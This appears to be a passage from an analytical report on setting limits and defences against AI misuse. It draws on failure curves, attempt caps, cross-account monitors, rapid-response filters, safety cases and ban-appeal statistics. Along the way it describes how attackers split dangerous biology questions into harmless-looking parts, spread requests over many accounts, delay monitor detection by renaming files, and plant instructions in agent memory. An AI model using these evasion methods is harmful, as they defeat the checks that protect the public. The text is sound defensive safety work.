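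The reductions look small partly because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs. Across all subjects, runs without a saved claim failed 30.0% and 32.6% of the time, so correcting the notes removed roughly all of the excess failures. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so the improvement may have come from corrections written next to the claims rather than from deletion.

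A model can be more likely to adopt a user's mistaken view when it sees notes from a past conversation than when it sees the whole conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that the models answered correctly without any history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken view 5.7% of the time when it saw the full earlier conversation. When it saw only the notes a memory system had extracted, it switched between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time, depending on the system. This is probably because the systems tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Replacing one system's notes with summaries of similar length that covered both speakers cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

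A retraction worked much better in Bensal and colleagues' test than in Shnaidman's. When the assistant objected and the user accepted the correction before the system wrote its notes, the rate of switched answers fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with one memory system and from 31.0% to 5.8% with another. The two studies may still be consistent, because Shnaidman required an almost complete return to normal, and a remaining rate of 6 or 7% could fail that standard. The user in the memory test also conceded during the original discussion, so the system could record the concession instead of the claim.

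Attackers can use memory in the same way. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tracked malicious instructions from the session in which an agent first met them to later sessions in which it acted on them. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though the effects varied widely. Instructions that aren't malicious can also cause trouble later. *MemSecBench* (2026) describes how an agent can save a temporary instruction without its time limit and then follow it as a permanent rule until someone corrects the memory.

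## Setting limits and interventions from the curves

A limit on attempts, examples or turns makes some attacks fail, but legitimate users also run into it. The limit is worth imposing if it can be expected to prevent more harm than it costs those users:

A × ΔF × H > L × c.

A is the number of attackers the limit affects, ΔF is the fall in each attacker's chance of success, and H is the harm of one success. L is the number of legitimate users the limit affects, and c is the burden on each of them.

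Suppose a cap on refused requests interrupts 10 attackers and 5,000 legitimate users a month, and lowers each attacker's chance of success from 80% to 60%. The cap prevents two successful attacks a month on average, so it is worthwhile if one success does at least 2,500 times as much harm as interrupting one legitimate user. That clearly justifies the cap when attackers want help with a dangerous pathogen, but not when they want a rude poem.

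The failure curve supplies only ΔF, which is the failure rate at the pressure attackers would otherwise reach minus the rate at the limit. The numbers of attackers and legitimate users come from the company's traffic and can matter more than ΔF. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier to spot cyberattacks from a model's internal activity. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless records of agents' work, it detected 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. If one record in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 93% of those, it would raise up to about 54 false alarms for every true one. That might justify a closer look at each flagged record, but it would hardly justify an automatic ban.

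When failure rises steadily, each step of pressure adds the same amount of failure, so the curve is less help in choosing a limit than other shapes are. The best limit then depends on where legitimate users begin to reach it.

| Shape | Rule it supports | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in attempts | Cap attempts early, because late caps prevent little | Attackers use many accounts |
| Threshold | Cap well below the threshold | New attacks and new models move it |
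| Constant hazard | Limit the number of turns | Attackers start new conversations |
| Saturation | Strengthen the first few turns | A short test can mistake a low hazard for zero |
| Hysteresis | Remove the old context, or lift restrictions late | Legitimate users stay restricted for longer |
| Rise and fall | Cap below the peak | A test with few levels can miss the peak |

### Capping the number of attempts

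If the attack failure rate falls as N^(−0.3), as in the earlier forecasting example, cutting the number of attempts N by a factor of ten only doubles that rate. The table shows values from that example's curve down to a cap of 10 attempts.

| Attempts allowed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failure rate | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

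Lowering the cap from 10,000 attempts to 1,000 reduces the success rate by 10 percentage points, while lowering it from 100 to 10 reduces it by 40. Most of the benefit therefore comes from caps so low that ordinary users may reach them. The figure for 10 attempts is rough because the power law is less accurate below about 20. A company considering a very low cap should measure the success rate at that cap directly.

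A cap on attempts prevents a much larger share of successful attacks when the model rarely fails. If every request has a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, an attacker succeeds 9.5% of the time with 1,000 attempts and 1.0% of the time with 100. Cutting the cap from 1,000 to 100 therefore prevents almost nine tenths of the successes, whereas the same cut in the table prevents only a quarter. A cap is a useful addition once a model is robust, but it is a poor substitute for making the model robust.

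### Following the person instead of the account

An attacker with 100 accounts and 100 attempts on each has 10,000 attempts in total, which raises the success rate in the table from 60% back to 90%. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how easily a large organisation can obtain accounts. Three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of under 700 per account, and used them to improve their own models. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Even with a cap of ten attempts per account, a network of that size could make 200,000 attempts.

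Attackers can also split a task into parts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and answered 1.3% correctly. When a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, the share answered correctly rose to 50.6%. The best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7% with the same limit of twelve calls per question. Some of the gain could come from lucky guesses on questions that GPT-5 had refused when asked directly. GPT-5 answered only about half of the parts, so a cap on refusals would slow this attack too. However, filters that examine one request at a time detected the parts less reliably than jailbreaks.

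The researchers propose judging a user's requests together and blocking the user once the combined evidence is strong enough, but an attacker who changes accounts escapes this as well. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that addresses this by grouping similar requests from different users and having a language model review the suspicious groups. In the test attack, one model split a hacking task among agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor, which examines each conversation alone, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

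| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Linking accounts helped moderately, but Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic becomes very large, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Attackers could also delay detection by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, which spread their requests over several groups. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens, so counting activity across sessions provides information that a cap on conversation length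 can't.

Companies can also make new accounts harder to get. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that when the company bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification, a paid plan and a hardware security key among the requirements for individuals. If an attacker needs 100 accounts to make 10,000 attempts, raising the cost of an account from $1 to $200 raises the total cost from $100 to $20,000.

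### A cap below a threshold

For a threshold, the crossing point N*, where failure reaches 50%, is much too late for a cap. The formula for examples in the prompt can give a better one. Solved for the number of examples at which failure reaches a tolerated rate p, it becomes

N(p) = [(log-odds of p − b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

In the earlier worked example, b was −6, γ was 0.75 and α was 0.5, so N* was 64. A failure rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, which puts the cap at (3.06/0.75)², or 16 examples. Setting the cap at half of N*, or 32 examples, would allow a failure rate of about 15%.

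The next table shows how the cap changes if the attacker adds another jailbreak, which raises b to −4.5, or if an update makes the model learn twice as much from each example, which raises γ to 1.5.

| Situation | Cap for 5% failure | Cap for 1% failure | Failure at 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 3 | 5% |
| Combined with another jailbreak | 4 | None possible | 18% |
| Updated model | 4 | 0 | 50% |

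With the added jailbreak, the model fails 1.1% of the time even without examples, so no cap on examples can keep failure below 1%. A developer who expects such combinations should build the safety margin into b. Allowing for a rise of 1.5 in the log-odds lowers the cap for 5% failure from 16 examples to 4, whereas halving the cap would lower it only to 8.

The developer also has to measure the curve again after every update. An update can make a model weaker, as the comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 suggested, and the old cap would then be too loose. Models often improve, though. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that testers at the British government's AI Security Institute went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules.

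The company can't easily enforce a low cap on examples by limiting prompt length. At about 125 tokens per example, as in the tests by Ackerman and Panickssery, 16 examples are only 2,000 tokens, and many ordinary documents are longer. The company would have to detect invented exchanges and cap their number. Alternatively, it could reduce γ by training the model on such attacks, which raises the cap for everyone.

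### When ending a conversation helps

Limiting the number of turns helps only if later turns still carry risk. The table compares a hazard of 5% at every turn with one that falls from 20% to 5%, then 1%, then zero.

| Cumulative failure by turn | 1 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5% | 14% | 23% | 64% |
| Falling hazard | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

After five turns, the model with a constant hazard and the model with a falling hazard look almost equally safe. Ending conversations at turn 5 instead of turn 20 cuts total failure from 64% to 23% for the first model but doesn't change it for the second. For the second model, the developer should work on the opening turn, where halving the hazard from 20% to 10% lowers total failure from 25% to 15%.

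A turn limit can even increase risk if the user opens a new chat. Suppose an attacker sends 20 messages. Under the constant hazard, four conversations of five turns carry the same 64% risk as one conversation of twenty. Under the falling hazard, each new conversation repeats the high-risk first turn, so the model could fail in at least one of the four short conversations 68% of the time, compared with 25% for one long one. The 68% assumes that the conversations are independent and that every request is equally hard. If the hazard falls only because the easy requests fail early, restarting helps the attacker less. In either case, a turn limit also needs a limit on restarts.

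Testers can also mistake a low hazard for zero. If the hazard stayed at 1% per turn after the third turn, failure would reach 37% by turn 20, and a limit at turn 5 would reduce it to 26%. Ruling out a 1% hazard with 95% confidence takes about 300 turns after the third without a failure, and a five-turn test of 100 conversations includes at most 200.

A fixed limit also ends many harmless conversations. A turn-level monitor, like the one Li and colleagues built, could instead end only conversations whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold set by the general criterion.

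### Clearing the context and lifting restrictions

If earlier pressure has made a model more likely to fail, limiting the next message comes too late. Shnaidman's tests suggested that it is more reliable to remove or replace the text that causes the effect, including any notes an agent has kept. Starting a new conversation loses any useful work in the old one, though a neutral summary of the task can save some of it.

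When the context must be kept, the company needs one pressure level for imposing a restriction and a lower one for lifting it. In the invented hysteresis example from the start, the failure rate at a pressure of 2 was 30% while pressure rose but 50% while it fell, and it dropped below 30% again only at zero pressure. A company that tolerates failure rates up to 30% can wait until the pressure passes 2 to restrict the conversation, but should lift the restriction only when the pressure reaches zero.

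Two levels also prevent a noisy monitor from switching a restriction on and off. If the estimated risk over seven turns is 10%, 22%, 18%, 21%, 17%, 8% and 4%, a single level of 20% imposes the restriction twice and lifts it twice. A rule that imposes the restriction at 20% and lifts it at 5% imposes it once and lifts it at the last turn.

However, a legitimate user who triggers a false alarm also waits longer. ChatGPT refused harmless image requests after refusing one photograph, which shows how annoying a lasting restriction can be. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem when ambiguous examples stayed too long in their monitor's memory and caused many false alarms. For harmful requests, a company would also have to measure its own recovery curve before choosing the two levels.

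### Finding the peak

If the failure rate rises and then falls as pressure increases, a model may look safe at the highest pressure even though it fails more often at lower ones. An attacker who can use any pressure up to a limit will choose the one that works best, so the relevant figure is the highest failure rate at or below the limit.

| Pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
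| Failure at this pressure | 5% | 20% | 45% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Highest failure with the limit here | 5% | 20% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Testing only at level 6 would show a 10% failure rate and miss the peak of 45%. A limit at level 3 or above would not lower the attacker's best result, while a limit at level 2 would cut it by more than half. Testing at a single level can be just as misleading with real models. On Llama 3.1 70B, a jailbreak with added essays worked far better at 8,000 tokens than at 128,000.

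A sensible test doubles the pressure from one level to the next, then adds levels around the one with the highest failure rate. This can still understate the risk, because different requests may fail most often at different levels. If half the requests fail only at level 3 and the other half only at level 5, the failure rate is 50% at each of those levels, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every request. Testers can check for this by recording whether each request failed at any level. They should compare the result with the same number of attempts at a single level, since extra attempts also raise the attacker's success rate.

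### What defences cost in false refusals

Defences that change how a model treats every request also have drawbacks for every user. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured these drawbacks on two small open models. One defence adds a safety reminder after the user's message. Another marks the message as data that the model shouldn't obey. The layered defence combines the two, then has the model reread its answer in a new context and replace it with a refusal if it is harmful.

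Each model received 300 HarmBench requests, first as one fixed prompt per request and then from an adaptive attacker that had ten attempts. The false refusal rate is the share of 250 safe but suspicious-looking prompts that the model declined.

| Model and defence | ASR, fixed prompt | ASR, ten attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
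| Qwen2.5 7B, marking | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, marking | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models but also the most false refusals. It was much less effective when the attacker had ten attempts, especially on Qwen. The fixed prompts were also misleading on Llama, where the reminder and the marking seemed equally good until the attacker could try again.

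Bayoumi and colleagues calculate that, on Qwen, adaptive attack success fell by 11.7 points for each percentage point of extra false refusals with the reminder, 6.3 with the marking and 2.9 with the layered defence. They conclude that as robustness increases, each further gain brings more false refusals. The evidence for this is weak, because the reminder caused only three more false refusals than no defence, so a few different answers would change its ratio greatly. On Llama, the same calculation gives about 2.1, 2.9 and 2.0 points, with no clear trend.

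Whether the layered defence is worth using depends on the mix of requests it receives. On Qwen, it prevented 29.3 successful attacks per 100 attempts and caused 10 extra refusals per 100 suspicious-looking but safe prompts. With one attack for every 1,000 such prompts, it would cause about 340 extra refusals for each successful attack it prevented. It would cause fewer in ordinary use, since most harmless requests look nothing like the test prompts.

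A version of the layered defence with fewer false refusals may be possible. The model's check of its own answers caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, yet it provided most of the defence's advantage over marking alone when Qwen faced fixed prompts. But the check depends on the model's own judgement, which may explain why the defence held up much better on Llama.

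An earlier design tried to spare legitimate users by adding protection only when a classifier found a request risky. The classifier labeled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that design. Any policy that acts only on warning signs offers no protection against the attacks its detector misses.

Most of the adaptive attacker's gain came from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 requests against the layered defence on Qwen, it succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and 41 when it couldn't, compared with 11 for the fixed prompts. A strict limit on attempts would therefore preserve much of the protection that the fixed test seemed to show, provided the limit applied across all of an attacker's accounts.

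### Patching after the first success

A company can watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly instead of trying to stop every attack in advance. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six kinds of attack on three models. The researchers had a language model write many variations of each successful example they observed, then used these to train a filter that screens incoming prompts.

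Given one example of each attack, the best version of this method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of altered versions that were new to the filter by a factor of more than 15. The average success rate was 12% without the variations and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at writing variations per attack. False refusals hardly increased, but the test may understate the increase because the filter's training included harmless prompts from the same collection that the test used.

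These results rest on a measured curve, but its horizontal axis is the number of attacks the defender has seen. The remaining 1.3% is the success rate for a single attempt, and an attacker could make many. If attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 73%. A mix of easy and hard requests would lower that figure.

With rapid response, some attacks will also succeed before the company blocks them. If a new jailbreak works 200 times a day and the company takes two days to block it, 400 successes get through. That may be tolerable for insults, but not if a single answer can cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response most suitable when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. It also requires the company to notice the jailbreak soon after it appears.

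### Turning a curve into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could base one on failure curves. The developer hires people to get around the safeguards and records how many harmful requests each person gets the system to fulfill over time. The resulting curves show how much longer a real attacker would need because of the safeguards.

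The next step converts time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, D is the damage from one success, f(t) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. Safeguards increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success. If someone would make Q requests a day without safeguards and needs E(r) days to evade the safeguards for r requests, the total time becomes r/Q + E(r) days.

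Suppose a harmful project needs 300 requests, at 10 a day. It takes 30 days without safeguards, and 90 if evading them adds a fifth of a day per request. Suppose also that 20 people a year begin such a project, and that a tenth of those who finish succeed. If 40% would be willing to spend 30 days on it and 5% would be willing to spend 90, the safeguards reduce expected successes from 0.8 a year to 0.1. The developer then subtracts the number expected to succeed without any AI help and compares the remainder with a limit set in advance.

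This method can also cover attackers who switch to new accounts after being banned. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the testers' accounts open but adding time to their record whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes three days and the attack triggers ten bans, the attacker needs another 30 days.

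The developer keeps testing after release and commits to fixing a dangerous weakness, or restricting access, within one month. In the paper's simulation, risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline was short enough. The deadline is arbitrary, and it would be too long for a harm that takes only days or needs only a few answers from the model. The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000, and Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The framework requires measured curves, but the published example uses illustrative numbers, so it is not evidence that any actual system is safe.

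The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers more general guidance in five steps. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. The evidence may include attacks by human testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks, preferably with outside involvement. The guidance leaves the choice of limits to the developer.

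*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts and how easily people can bypass the safeguards. Companies should publish these results for each major version of a service, since the same model may have different safeguards in different products. The report also finds that current evaluations concentrate on the model and leave gaps in testing access controls and monitoring after release. These gaps include the testing of account limits and bans.

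### How companies treat accounts

The public enforcement rules of the large AI companies describe escalating penalties but give no curve or number. OpenAI may send a warning, temporarily suspend an account or permanently close it, and users can appeal. Trying to bypass safeguards can lead to a warning, and continued violations can lead to closure. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and any earlier violations among the factors the company considers. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations as a reason for a ban.

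Escalation makes sense under several of the failure curves, since a person who keeps trying is more likely to be an attacker and closer to succeeding. But OpenAI doesn't publish how many violations lead to each step. Keeping these thresholds secret makes it harder for attackers to stay just below them and for outsiders to check whether they are reasonable.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. The table combines Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* from 2025 and 2026.

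| January to June | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose about sixteenfold and overturned bans about fortyfold. The wording of the reports also changed, from usage policy violations in 2025 to a wider set of rules in 2026 that includes unsupported regions, so the counts for the two years may not be fully comparable.

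Only 0.4% of bans in 2026 were overturned, but the true share of mistaken bans could be much higher because fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed. If the other bans had been mistaken as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and the owners of thousands of fake accounts have little reason to. Reviewing a random sample of all banned accounts would give a much better estimate.
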